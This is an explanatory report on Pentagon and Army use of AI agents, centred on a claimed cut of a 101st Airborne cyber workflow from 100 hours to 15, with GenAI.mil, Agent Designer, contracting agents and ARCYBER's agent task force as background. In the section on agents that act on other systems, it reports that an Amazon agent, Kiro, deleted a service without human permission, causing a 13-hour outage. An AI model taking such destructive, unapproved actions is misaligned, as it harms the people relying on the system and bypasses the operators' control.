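# The Army AI Agent Said to Cut a 101st Airborne Cyber Workflow from 100 Hours to 15

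## What was announced, and by whom

In November 2026, the lead of the GenAI Task Force, a Pentagon team that helps military units use generative AI, said that an AI agent had cut a cyber workflow of the U.S. Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Soldiers at Fort Campbell, the division's home base, helped build the agent. The Pentagon has spent the past year pressing its staff to use generative AI for everyday work.

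Only that summary of the remark is available, with no transcript or first-hand account. The summary omits the exact wording, date and occasion, as well as the name of the workflow, its end product, the AI model behind the agent and the platform it runs on. It is also unclear who counted the hours, and whether they measure labor or elapsed time. The word "cyber" only loosely identifies the workflow, since it covers both hunting for an intruder in a network and the paperwork of maintaining that network.

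The speaker is also unnamed. The obvious candidate is Army Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who led the task force in May and July 2026, but officers change posts often and no source attributes the remark to him. The speaker was describing the results of their own team, whose job is to produce such savings.

### The division and its base

The 101st Airborne Division, nicknamed the "Screaming Eagles", became known as a parachute division in the Second World War. It still has "Airborne" in its name but now goes into battle mainly by helicopter, which the Army calls air assault. The division is based at Fort Campbell, on the border between Kentucky and Tennessee. Special operations units share the base, so "soldiers at Fort Campbell" may not all belong to the 101st.

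The 101st Airborne Division is a fighting formation that has to be ready to deploy at short notice. In the U.S. Army's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team 101st Airborne Division continuous transformation media roundtable*, Col. Richard Ryan Bell, who commands one of the division's brigades, took questions about an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, meant to certify that his troops could deploy rapidly anywhere in the world. A division like this also has its own networks, and the people who run and protect them must prepare for the field as well. Because it is not a specialist cyber organisation, a result from its staff may not carry over to one.

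### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to a prompt. In a chatbot, a person asks a question, the model answers, and the person decides what to do next. If a task has ten steps, the person carries each result to the next step and explains the background again in each new conversation.

An AI agent starts from the same kind of model and adds standing instructions, reference material and sometimes software tools, so that it can carry out several steps of a task. Suppose an office has to check a folder of forms against a regulation. An agent with the right tools could open the first form, compare it with the rule, record what is missing and go on to the next, then draft a list of faults for a clerk to review. The software feeds the result of each step back to the model, which picks the following step. (The forms are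 only an illustration. Nothing ties them to Fort Campbell.)

The military also uses the word "agent" for something simpler. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, an official account of a training session at an Air Force base in Oklahoma, describes agents as narrow assistants for one task, which a user can build in plain English without writing code. The instructors showed how a service member could set one up to rely on a single authoritative document, such as the rules on dress and appearance. An ordinary chatbot asked whether a uniform item is allowed may answer from its training data, which could be out of date or come from another service. An agent tied to the current rules works from the right text. It can still misread that text, but the user knows where to check.

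"Agent" can mean a question-and-answer assistant with one document attached, or a system that does most of a job by itself. The first could save soldiers hours of searching manuals but leave every other step to them, while the second could take over other steps too. The summary of the Fort Campbell claim fits either kind of agent.

The announcement also uses the office term "workflow," which means a repeated sequence of steps that ends in a defined product, such as a report or a checked list. If the speaker used the word in that sense, the 100 hours cover one run of a recurring job, and the division saves time on every run. There is also no detail on how often the division does the job.

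### The task force and its leaders

The Pentagon announced the task force in May 2026. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers federal officials, reported on 1 July that the task force's job is to place technical experts inside operational units to work out how those units can use AI in their missions. This can help because a central office can give everyone a login but doesn't know which tasks take up a division's time, and the soldiers who do know may not know what the software can do.

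The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes AI across the department, set a second aim, to "rapidly institutionalize proven AI capabilities". Under that aim, an agent that works in one unit is a candidate for use in many, and a reported cut from 100 hours to 15 is an argument for adopting it more widely. The claim alone does not establish whether the Fort Campbell agent is proven in that sense.

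By July the team had people with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The 101st has long reported to the corps, so Fort Campbell would have been an unsurprising next stop.

OrangeSlices AI's *DoW taps Ryan Hetrick to be GenAI.mil Task Force Lead*, a notice on a trade site for government contractors, describes Hetrick as an Army cyber officer who had been the lead for future operations and AI in the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of U.S. Cyber Command that works against foreign hackers. ("DoW" is the Department of War, the name the Trump administration has used for the Defense Department since September 2025.) He had also presented work on AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems perform as they should, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre. A leader with that record would know what a cyber workflow involves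 and how easily a test can make a system look better than it is. If the claim was his, his experience is a reason to take it seriously, but not a substitute for the measurements.

His operations lead, Air Force Capt. Anthony McHugh, studied economics at the Air Force Academy and then took a master's at New York University that centred on econometrics, according to ExecutiveGov. Econometrics uses statistics to estimate effects from data, such as a new tool's effect on how long a job takes. The task force therefore had someone in its leadership who was trained to test a before-and-after figure properly, but it is not yet clear whether anyone did so here.

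### GenAI.mil

The task force is also called the GenAI.mil Task Force, after the department-wide generative AI website that the Pentagon opened in December 2025. The site started with Gemini, Google's family of models, and serves military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, reports that the site's tools are certified for controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret but is still protected. They also meet Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security grade for unclassified data.

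That opens the site to a wide range of staff work. But if the Fort Campbell agent runs on GenAI.mil under that certification, it cannot take in classified material, and soldiers must be able to do the workflow without any. GenAI.mil is only a reasonable first guess for the platform, based on the shared name.

Much of the work officials have in mind for the site is clerical. AFCEA quotes Hudgins, a commissioned officer, who estimated that administrative chores, the "institutional housekeeping" of military life, took two to three hours a day, perhaps more. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes the department's leaders speaking openly about using AI to write documents for lawmakers, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, encouraging staff to do so.

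The site reached one million unique users in just over a month, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to Hale. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) puts the count at almost 1.7 million at the start of July. The latest figure is from late September, when the Pentagon's top AI officer said the site had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

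These numbers aren't directly comparable. "Unique users" normally means everyone who has ever signed in, counted once each, whereas a weekly count includes only people who used the site that week. If the July figure was a running total, use grew more by September than the difference of about 300,000 suggests. All the figures come from a department that wants the site to succeed, and the official who gave the September figure also argued against calls to slow AI development, which he likened to "unilateral disarmament". There is no particular reason to doubt the figures as counts of people. But someone who asked one question counts the same as someone who ran an agent every morning, so the totals don't measure how common work like that at Fort Campbell has become.

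The Air Force made a similar point in its account of the Tinker workshop, warning that access "is not the same as fluency". Josh Marcuse, director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, argued there that people have to learn the tools by using them, not from slides. Google supplies Gemini and has an interest in its wider use, but the overflow crowd suggests that many staff felt they needed help.

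Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT have been on the site alongside Gemini since the end of August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) dates the announcement to 31 August 2026 and calls the addition long anticipated. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model is a military edition, ChatGPT Mil, which staff may use for controlled unclassified information. By November, the site therefore offered models from three companies, so confirming that the 101st's agent runs there would not be enough to identify its model.

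Officials had been describing large time savings from agents well before November. In May, Michael told reporters that the agentic tools on the site, which had been arriving since December, were a "tremendous success". Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026) reports that he said people used them for "the mundane part of their job" and gave the example of a "two-week task". The article sums up the leaders' message as weeks of work compressed into hours. The Fort Campbell claim is more specific. It names a division and gives figures for before and after, so an outsider could in principle check it.

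## How an agent is built with a military unit

Soldiers at Fort Campbell helped build the 101st's agent, but no public account describes how they did it. Other military users have described their own agents, and Google publishes a manual for the agent-building tool on GenAI.mil. Building an agent takes less technical skill than it sounds, because most of the effort goes into writing down existing work precisely enough for software to follow.

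### Agent Designer

Google added that tool, Agent Designer, to GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) presented it as a way to automate, without programming, repetitive administrative tasks such as drafting award submissions or breaking a large project into a checklist. The user describes in ordinary English what the agent should do, and the software drafts the agent's instructions. The user can then rewrite them, attach reference files and test the agent.

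Building an agent this way does not retrain the language model, so two agents on the same Gemini model differ only in the instructions, files and connections their builders gave them.

Google Cloud's *Agent Designer*, the manual for the commercial edition, distinguishes single-step agents, which do one well-defined task alone, from multi-step agents, in which a main agent assigns parts of the job to subagents. Users can also schedule agents to run. Google has since renamed the commercial tool, and Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview* describes another option, a fixed sequence of steps that can include human approval. The edition on GenAI.mil may lack some of these features. In the commercial edition, an agent can use only the data and tools that an administrator allows, and a military administrator is unlikely to allow broader access. The GenAI.mil edition, like the rest of the platform,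 is for unclassified work only.

Staff took to it quickly. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) quotes an official who counted more than 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks, where a session is one use of one agent by one person. That comes to about 11 sessions per agent. Since a popular agent can draw thousands of sessions in a week, many others must have gone almost unused. Making an agent is evidently easier than finding a task people will keep using it for.

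### From a job to a set of instructions

The builder starts with staff complaints about tedious work and picks one task that recurs often and ends in a recognizable product. In *AI in Contracting*, Jewell (2026), who runs an innovation branch in Army Contracting Command, advises thinking small and doubts that AI will save "thousands of man hours from complete, overarching processes". Jewell has in mind gains like cutting one task from 30 minutes to five for hundreds of specialists. That example involves simpler software that repeats fixed steps, but the advice covers language models too. By that standard, the Fort Campbell result is unusually large if the 100 hours cover a whole process, but it is easier to believe if most of those hours went into one tedious part.

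An easy mistake at this stage is to choose a job whose value lies in judgment. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two officials' remarks on this at a conference on 5 November. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser on the Army's intelligence staff, said that AI had proved useful for recognizing targets automatically. Automated intelligence analysis, he said, "doesn't exist today", although AI can speed up the research behind it. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, had found AI most useful for taking people off "non-value activities". Neither gave measurements, but both see many projects, and they agree that AI is less suited to work that depends on judgment.

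Next, the builder writes down the steps of the task. One example is the after-action report, which sets out the lessons of an exercise or operation. Agents that draft these reports are among the most popular on the site, according to the official who spoke to Breaking Defense. To list the steps, the builder needs a few finished reports and an hour or two with the people who write them. The steps, in order, are to collect observations from each company, sort them by subject, separate what happened from why it happened, propose a fix, and name an office to carry it out.

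Such lists often describe the official procedure and leave out what people actually do. A sergeant may know that one unit always sends its notes late, or that the commander returns any report that lacks a map. If nobody writes that down, the agent will work without that knowledge.

The list then becomes the agent's standing instructions. Google Cloud gives pairs of weak and strong examples of such instructions. In one pair, the weak example, "Create an agent for sales emails," becomes a request to look up the customer's company, summarize its business and suggest how the product could help. Google also recommends setting limits on length, tone and content, and telling the agent to ask questions before it starts.

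An agent told only to "write a report from these notes" has to choose the after-action report's headings itself, and it may well fill in a missing date with a plausible one. Better instructions specify the headings, rule out any event that is not in the notes, and require the agent to ask for a missing date before drafting.

### Documents, data and the power to act

The next step is grounding, which means tying the agent's answers to chosen documents, as the Air Force instructors did with the dress rules. The builder attaches the current regulation or template, and the agent should then answer from it and cite the passage.

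In the commercial edition, the software loads attached files into the model again on every turn of a conversation, up to a combined limit of 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 600,000 English words. For policy manuals and other large libraries, Google Cloud instead recommends connecting a data store that the software can search for relevant passages.

Instructors at the Tinker workshop saw consistency as another benefit of grounding. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, supervisors in different squadrons can read the same long instruction on uniforms and interpret it differently, whereas one grounded agent can give everyone the same answer. If the builder attached last year's regulation, though, everyone gets last year's rule, with a citation. Grounding also makes invented answers less likely, but Jewell warns that a model can still produce a response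 with no basis in the source documents, especially when the subject is new to it.

So far the agent only produces text, which a soldier reads and copies wherever it is needed. Agents like this, which run on instructions and documents alone, are often called prompt-only agents. Their mistakes have no effect beyond the text until a person acts on them.

Some agents can also act on other systems, for example by replying to an email or updating software. To build one, the user connects tools as well as documents, and an administrator has to grant the permissions. The agent can then finish steps that a person would otherwise do by hand, but a mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it. According to Breaking Defense, an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly set out to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting over. It needed no human permission, and the service was down for 13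 hours.

An approval step lowers that risk. In one of Google's examples, AI drafts a report and a user has to approve it before publication. Google Cloud has also announced agents that start on a schedule or when a set event occurs, along with ways to inspect, test and approve what they do.

GenAI.mil seems to be partway between the two kinds. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, said in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that the site was changing from a chat interface into a platform that "can run tasks on its own", but the examples that officials and Google give are mostly drafts and summaries. The Army's Project Griffin is more ambitious. It aims for agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically (*Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, 2026).

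A prompt-only agent could remove a large share of the 100 hours in the Fort Campbell figure if most of them went into reading and writing, but not if they went into making changes on one machine after another.

### Testing, checking and upkeep

Before anyone relies on an agent, the builder should test it on old cases with known answers. Agent Designer has a preview pane for this, and Google Cloud recommends testing at each stage of the build. A unit with 20 finished after-action reports, for instance, could use ten to write the agent's instructions and keep the other ten for the test. The agent would draft those ten again from the original notes, and staff would list every important difference to see which instructions to change.

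A common shortcut is to test the agent on the same examples used to develop its instructions, which makes it look better than it is. Testing only on tidy cases has the same effect, so the test set should include notes with gaps and contradictions.

The Pentagon has its own test and evaluation staff, and the agents on GenAI.mil have a formal authorization to operate. An official told Breaking Defense that the authorization shows the system meets "rigorous security controls". Those controls protect information and do not ensure that a particular agent reads a particular regulation correctly. A central team could hardly have checked each of the more than 100,000 agents created in five weeks, so in practice the unit has to check its own agent's accuracy.

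A person then has to check each product. Jewell suggests aiming for a draft that is 70 to 90 percent complete, which a professional then questions and finishes. The reviewer should ask whether the draft is the expected output, what is missing and what is inaccurate. Missing material is the hardest to spot, because a draft can read well even when it omits an observation. The reviewer has to go back to the notes to find it. The time spent on this work should be included in the hours counted after automation.

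A tested agent can spread quickly. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says users can share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment", and the department supplied several ready-made ones at the start. Upkeep is easier to neglect. Military personnel change jobs every two to three years, according to AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, so an agent that only its maker understands may not outlast the maker's next move. That article, which Google sponsored, sensibly proposes designing agents around standard roles instead of individual habits.

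Someone also has to replace the attached documents when the rules change and repeat the tests when the model changes. New models now reach GenAI.mil quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived about eight weeks after its commercial release, and AFCEA reports that the later Gemini 3.5 Flash arrived on the day of its commercial release. Users get better models sooner, but instructions that worked well with one model may work differently with the next. A unit that kept its ten test cases can rerun them in a morning to check.

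### Three agents for Army contracts

The 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, has put several of these steps into practice. The brigade handles contracts for Army units, including III Armored Corps, and began using three agents across the brigade on 8 April 2026. Rodriguez (2026), in *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support*, an official Army account, says they run on GenAI.mil. All three handle paperwork that comes before a contract is awarded.

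The first agent drafts market research reports. Before the Army buys something, contracting staff research which companies could supply it and on what terms, and record their findings in one of these reports. Rodriguez does not list the agent's inputs, but an agent for this job would need at least a description of what the unit wants, information about possible suppliers and the brigade's template.

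The second agent drafts performance work statements, which set out the results a contractor must deliver and leave the method to the contractor. For example, a statement might require grass no higher than four inches rather than weekly mowing. The unit that needs the work has to supply the standard. If the standard is vague, the agent can turn it into polished prose that is just as vague, and the two sides may end up arguing over it during the contract.

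The third agent reviews draft work statements and should return a list of faults for a person to correct. The U.S. Army's *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, which covers a separate set of tools, describes requirements packages that run to hundreds of pages and can contradict themselves. Contradictions can confuse bidders and lead to formal protests and delays. A model can compare page 12 with page 240 without fatigue, but it cannot determine whether the unit asked for the right thing. If the same Gemini model both drafts and reviews, it may also miss in review the kind of error it made in drafting.

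Both the contract specialists and the units they buy for can use all three agents. This shared access may be the most useful part of the arrangement, since a unit can check its draft before sending it to the contracting office and avoid having it sent back.

Rodriguez does not describe how people check the output. Jewell, who works in another part of Army contracting, insists that AI tools produce drafts and that contracting professionals make the decisions, such as whether a price is fair and reasonable. The 418th probably works the same way, but that is an inference from general practice.

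The brigade does not report a measured result either. Rodriguez writes that the agents make the work faster and improve quality and compliance, but gives no figures for any of the three. Timing may be one reason. If the brigade built the agents in Agent Designer, it had 29 days between the tool's launch and the day they went live, which left little time to record how long the work had taken before. The article appeared less than two months later, when many of the purchases were probably still under way.

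Two accounts from outside the brigade allow a rough comparison. Jewell says that under the old methods, market research took weeks and a statement of work took months. Kliger's team told Nextgov that a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency used generative AI to cut the drafting of statements of work "from weeks to hours", which helped to secure $1 million in last-minute funding. Both are recollections of individual cases, and the second may not have involved an agent. They make a large saving in drafting time at Fort Hood plausible but don't show that one occurred.

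*Augmenting Pre-Award Contracting Processes*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, recommends testing AI tools in controlled pilot programs and training staff. It is unclear whether the 418th ran a pilot before going brigade-wide. The 418th has made its work easy for other contracting offices to copy. They can adapt the text of the agents' instructions to their own templates, and the 905th Contracting Battalion is doing something similar. Each office still has to test the instructions on its own cases, because its templates differ.

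### Why the experts go to the unit

Contract specialists could build their own agents because their rules are written down, but much of the procedure in an operations center is unwritten and changes with events. An expert sitting with the staff can see which steps they skip, what they do twice and which screen they copy figures from. The expert can also show them a rough version of the agent the same day and see where it fails.

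U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, tried this during Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran that began in February 2026. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the command moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building onto the floor of its operations center. Operators brought them problems, and the specialists had to deliver a first working version of an app within 24 hours, then improve it based on the operators' comments. According to Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, they made about 33 apps in the first two weeks.

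One tool sorted through State Department cables for the command's political adviser and summarized those likely to affect its missions, such as cables about overflight restrictions. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander a summary of the past day's movements, including how many were late. Samuelson said the summary used to take "a team of probably four to five people hours". He may have meant four or five hours of work in total, or four or five people each working for hours. The second reading makes the saving several times larger. The 15 seconds is the software's response time and excludes the time needed to build the tool or check its output.

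The specialists built these tools on Maven Smart System, not GenAI.mil. Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, combines many streams of military data, including classified intelligence. The data on aircraft and cargo were already going into Maven, which helps to explain the pace. A team that first had to obtain the data and permission to use them would have needed longer. Some of the prototypes are still in use, which is a respectable outcome for 24-hour prototypes.

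An intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division built its own AI tools without outside experts. Warrant Officer Charles Davis, the chief maintenance officer of the 319th Intelligence and Electronic Warfare Battalion at Fort Bragg, built them himself, also in Maven. "No one told me I couldn't," he told DefenseScoop (*An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*). The tools combine records on personnel, equipment and property so that staff can see in real time how ready the battalion is to deploy. Commanders need this information often because the 82nd has to be able to go anywhere in the world within 18 hours. The battalion began using the tools two months before GenAI.mil opened. Its leaders say the tools reduce monotonous staff work, but they don't say how many hours they save.

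Davis already knew the work, which an embedded expert has to learn. But this arrangement depends on a unit happening to have someone like him, and the rest of the Army may not know what he is building. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told DefenseScoop that his office struggles to catch duplicate efforts across a force of more than a million people. The Army also took another soldier-made tool, VECTOR, offline for a compliance review. Its maker had advertised that it used historical promotion data, but officials said it had no access to such data. An expert from a central team can ask about permissions before soldiers rely on a tool, and can share good ideas between units.

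The GenAI.mil Task Force works in this last way. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reports that its members at Fort Bragg had begun to put agents into use and were there "to reduce workflows from days to minutes". The phrase comes from a LinkedIn post by the Pentagon's research and engineering office. It does not specify a workflow, and it could equally describe the visit's aim or its result. The agents probably run on GenAI.mil, since the task force exists to speed up the use of that site, but Collins does not say so explicitly.

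Fort Campbell looks like the same method applied at another base. The Pentagon announced the task force on 20 May 2026 as a 180-day pilot (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). If the 180 days began then, they ended on 16 November, the same month the task force's leader cited the cut from 100 hours to 15, so the team had a strong incentive to present its best result.

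## Army cyber work and where agents enter it

Cyber workflows at a division can differ considerably from those at ARCYBER, the Army's cyber command. Division staff spend much of their time keeping their own network running and showing that it follows the rules. ARCYBER defends the whole Army network and searches it for intruders every day. The Army has said far more in public about agents at ARCYBER than about agents in any division's cyber staff.

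### What a division's cyber staff do

A division's signal staff section, the G-6, runs the division's network. The U.S. Army manual *Techniques for Department of Defense Information Network Operations* (2019) lists the section's duties, which include planning the network for the division's command posts, tracking the condition of every component and link, and writing the signal part of the division's orders.

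Within the G-6, a cybersecurity cell controls access to systems, manages software updates and security patches, watches for anything unusual that could disrupt the network, and restores service after an incident interrupts it. The division also has a network operations and security center, which keeps the network running from day to day. The center takes direction from and reports its status to a regional cyber center, which is responsible for the Army's networks across a theater.

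Much of this is compliance work. Suppose a higher headquarters orders every unit to fix a newly discovered flaw within ten days. The staff have to read the order, identify which of the division's machines have the flaw, install the fix, explain any exceptions and report the result. An agent given the order and an inventory of machines could list the affected ones and draft the report. It couldn't patch a laptop that is switched off in a storage container, and someone would still have to find it. If the fix would disable a system the division needs that week, the commander can delay it, but has to coordinate with the higher headquarters and comply as soon as the situation allows.

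Since the Army published that manual, the 101st has formed the 21st Division Signal Battalion. Army Times' *101st airborne tests new battalions designed for large scale battles* reports that the division did so in the months before a large air assault exercise at Fort Campbell. Some of the signal work has probably moved to the new battalion, though the tasks should be much the same.

A network enterprise center, separate from the division, is mostly responsible for Fort Campbell's own network. The center provides IT services across the region and defends its part of the Pentagon's network, according to the U.S. Army. Its staff also do cyber work at Fort Campbell, but the November claim was about a workflow of the 101st.

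A division also has a cyber operations officer. Under the U.S. Army's *Cyberspace Operations and Electromagnetic Warfare* (2021), this officer helps fit cyber operations into the division's plans, proposes targets for cyberattack and helps request those attacks from outside the division. The job has little to do with patches, but preparing an attack request could also count as a cyber workflow. It would probably involve classified information, which would rule out GenAI.mil.

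The 100 hours at the 101st could have gone into any of these jobs. Signal annexes, risk assessments and compliance reports consist mainly of reading and writing, so they suit an agent that soldiers can build without special permissions. Compliance is perhaps the best guess, because it recurs, ends in a defined product and involves a lot of comparing long lists.

Other Army projects aim to reduce the same burden. The 4th Infantry Division is testing a new command-and-control system, and cybersecurity teams scan its software continuously as new pieces arrive. The division's commander said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that taking the finished system apart for security scans "would take forever". *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a plan to have AI vet vendors' code in an isolated environment before the code joins the Army's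 network.

Large time savings in Army cyber work don't always depend on AI. Wills (2026) reports in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* that an ARCYBER team cut security approvals from months to a couple of hours by building a platform on which developers write and secure software together. If the 101st reorganized its workflow while building the agent, part of the time saved may have come from that change.

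### A defensive workflow, step by step

Defending a network against an intruder follows a fairly standard sequence. In an invented example, not based on the 101st's workflow, somebody logs in to a supply clerk's account at an Army base in Texas at 2 a.m. from an unfamiliar laptop and copies 4,000 files.

1. Collect the logs. A log is a computer's record of events such as logins, file transfers and blocked connections. Software gathers logs from laptops, servers and firewalls into one place. This step needs access to live systems, because someone has to set up each feed and repair it when it fails.

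2. Sort the alerts. Detection software flags the login along with hundreds of other events, most of them harmless. The clerk may be on an exercise in Poland, where it is nine in the morning. An analyst checks each alert against explanations like that one, which is mostly reading.

3. Connect related events. The analyst finds that the clerk opened a suspicious email two days earlier, and that two more laptops have since contacted the same outside address. This is reading and searching too, but across many more records than a person can comfortably hold in mind.

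4. Judge the effect on the mission. The three laptops handle ammunition requests for a brigade that leaves for an exercise on Thursday. An agent could find that connection if someone had written down what each machine is for. Often nobody has, and the analyst has to call the brigade.

5. Recommend an action. The staff could disable the account, cut all three laptops off the network, or watch the intruder for a few hours to learn more. Writing up the options is desk work. Choosing one is a decision for the commander, since isolating the laptops also stops the ammunition requests. Carrying out the choice again needs access to live systems.

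6. Write the report. The higher headquarters needs to know what happened, when, on which machines, and what the unit did about it. Nearly all of this is reading and writing.

An agent that handles only text could therefore sort the alerts, connect the events and draft the report, as long as someone exported the logs for it. It could also draft the commander's options, but it could not isolate a laptop.

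A serious intrusion may be more than a division can handle. Under the Army's 2021 manual, the G-6 staff identifies weak points that the unit can't protect well enough without outside defensive support. That support can come from a Cyber Protection Team, specialists who search a network for intruders and help remove them.

### Gabriel Nimbus

ARCYBER collects its logs in a data platform called Gabriel Nimbus. According to the U.S. Army, it is the command's main system for defensive cyber operations, and staff also use it to monitor user activity and hunt for intruders.

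The Army had to collect the data before it could use AI. AFCEA's *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks*, which draws on an interview with Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett when she led ARCYBER, describes logs arriving in nearly real time from twice as many devices as a few years before. Barrett said some Army organizations had run their own networks without the right sensors, and investigating an incident on one of them was "like walking into an empty room". The Army has since been merging these networks into one. It has also tested a smaller version of the platform for units in the field, but it isn't clear whether the 101st uses it.

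With the data in place, ARCYBER added two AI tools. NimbusAI, which the Army calls an "intelligent workflow engine", is meant to alert analysts to likely threats so they don't have to search for them. GuardianGPT is a chat interface. An analyst could ask it in plain English which computers had contacted a certain address in the past week, without writing a database query. Together, the tools turn network data into briefings for commanders. They appear to take over much of the sorting, connecting and reporting, and they leave the soldier to assess the threat and choose a response.

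These tools are in use. Capt. Ryan Brown, who leads platform and integration work for the command's data team, said in the Army's account that NimbusAI "empowers one analyst to act as many". But the Army gives no times for any task before or after the change, so any time savings from Gabriel Nimbus can't be compared with those reported for the 101st.

ARCYBER has one before-and-after figure, though it isn't tied to Gabriel Nimbus. In October 2026 the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). That is a cut of more than 98 percent, compared with 85 percent at the 101st. The figure is better read as a sign of how impressed Eubank is than as a measurement, because Ceder doesn't report what the work was.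 An officer who takes six months over something has usually been doing other things as well, and the agent's two days may not include the time needed to check its work.

U.S. Cyber Command, the joint command above ARCYBER, has made a similar claim about a more specific task. CyberScoop's *Cyber Command touts AI-driven gains in cybersecurity, network monitoring* reports that the command's executive director, Morgan Adamski, said generative AI had cut the analysis of malicious traffic from days and weeks to hours and minutes. Analyzing traffic largely involves sorting and connecting records, which is where a language model should help most.

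### Task Force Lexington

ARCYBER builds its agents in a small unit called Task Force Lexington. The command set it up in April 2026, after some of its people visited technologists on the West Coast and concluded that a small group should work only on AI. Eubank revealed it on 19 August at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia. It then had eight to ten members, soldiers and civilians, under a lieutenant colonel about to become a colonel, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Anyone in the command can bring it a request. Requests include help with situation reports and agents for red teaming, which means playing the attacker.

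The task force models each agent on an existing cyber job, such as host analyst, who examines individual computers for signs of intrusion, or data engineer, who puts data into a form that others can use. Eubank describes the procedure in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. The agent gets a work role and a job qualification record, which for a human lists the skills to demonstrate before working in that role. It goes through training and then carries out a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, the staff teach it the right way and it "retrains itself".

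Eubank did not explain what that retraining involves. The team may be adjusting the underlying model or only rewriting instructions and adding examples, as the builders of GenAI.mil agents do. The second approach takes far fewer resources and would fit the pace better, since the task force created and trained its first agents in about 45 days.

Giving an agent a job title, as if it were a new colleague, makes it easier to decide which systems it may access and who should check its work. But a qualification list written for people may miss mistakes that people rarely make. For example, a language model can report a log entry that doesn't exist, which a soldier trained to read logs is unlikely to do. Tests for agents should therefore cover these mistakes too.

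The task force has chosen not to use commercial frontier models, the most capable models that large AI companies sell. Eubank said this was partly because of cost, since those companies charge by the token. GenAI.mil does rely on such models, so if the 101st's agent runs there, it probably has little in common with ARCYBER's.

Some of the task force's work was in daily use by August. DefenseScoop reports that ARCYBER's agents had taken on red team roles and that 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searched the Pentagon's network every day. Eubank did not say how many intrusions they had found or how many of their alerts were false.

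The larger plan, for an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, is less advanced. By 12 October the task force had "mapped out" the team, including network analysts and analytic support, and had built the agents and begun training them in a sandbox, a closed test environment, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). People check the agents' work and retrain them before letting them onto the Army's live network "over time". Eubank did not specify how many of the roles had reached the live network, so the complete team was still a plan, with parts of it in operation.

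A person still supervises all of this work, and humans remain responsible for any risk. Ceder reports that a governance board at ARCYBER decides whether an agent may later do a particular task unsupervised. Supervisors need to understand the agents, and the Pentagon is now making AI part of cybersecurity staff's training, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*.

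ARCYBER is sharing the task force's tools with other military cyber organizations. Eubank named the command that defends the Pentagon's networks as one recipient but did not mention divisions. The 101st's agent most likely came from elsewhere.

### The April exercise

Task Force Lexington builds agents inside the Army. A second effort buys them from industry. It grew out of a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis without touching a real network. On 27 April 2026 the Army brought 14 executives from technology and security companies to the Pentagon for half a day, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, an opponent used AI during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific to attack Army networks continuously and adapt faster than human defenders could respond.

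The executives had two problems to discuss: how agents could improve defense across all of the Army's networks, and how to deal with the weaknesses that come from old systems and mismatched networks. The second may be harder, since an agent can't defend a system that sends it no data.

Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names 12 of the companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. They also discussed ways to lure and mislead an attacker's AI agents, and which defensive processes the Army could eventually automate completely. "It's not just about augmenting the human," Eubank told reporters.

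Companies that sell AI security products are likely to recommend them, and the Army seems to have been aware of this. Eubank came away with 19 points to follow up, none of them a specific product, and the Army planned to test promising tools in 30- to 90-day pilots before buying them in quantity.

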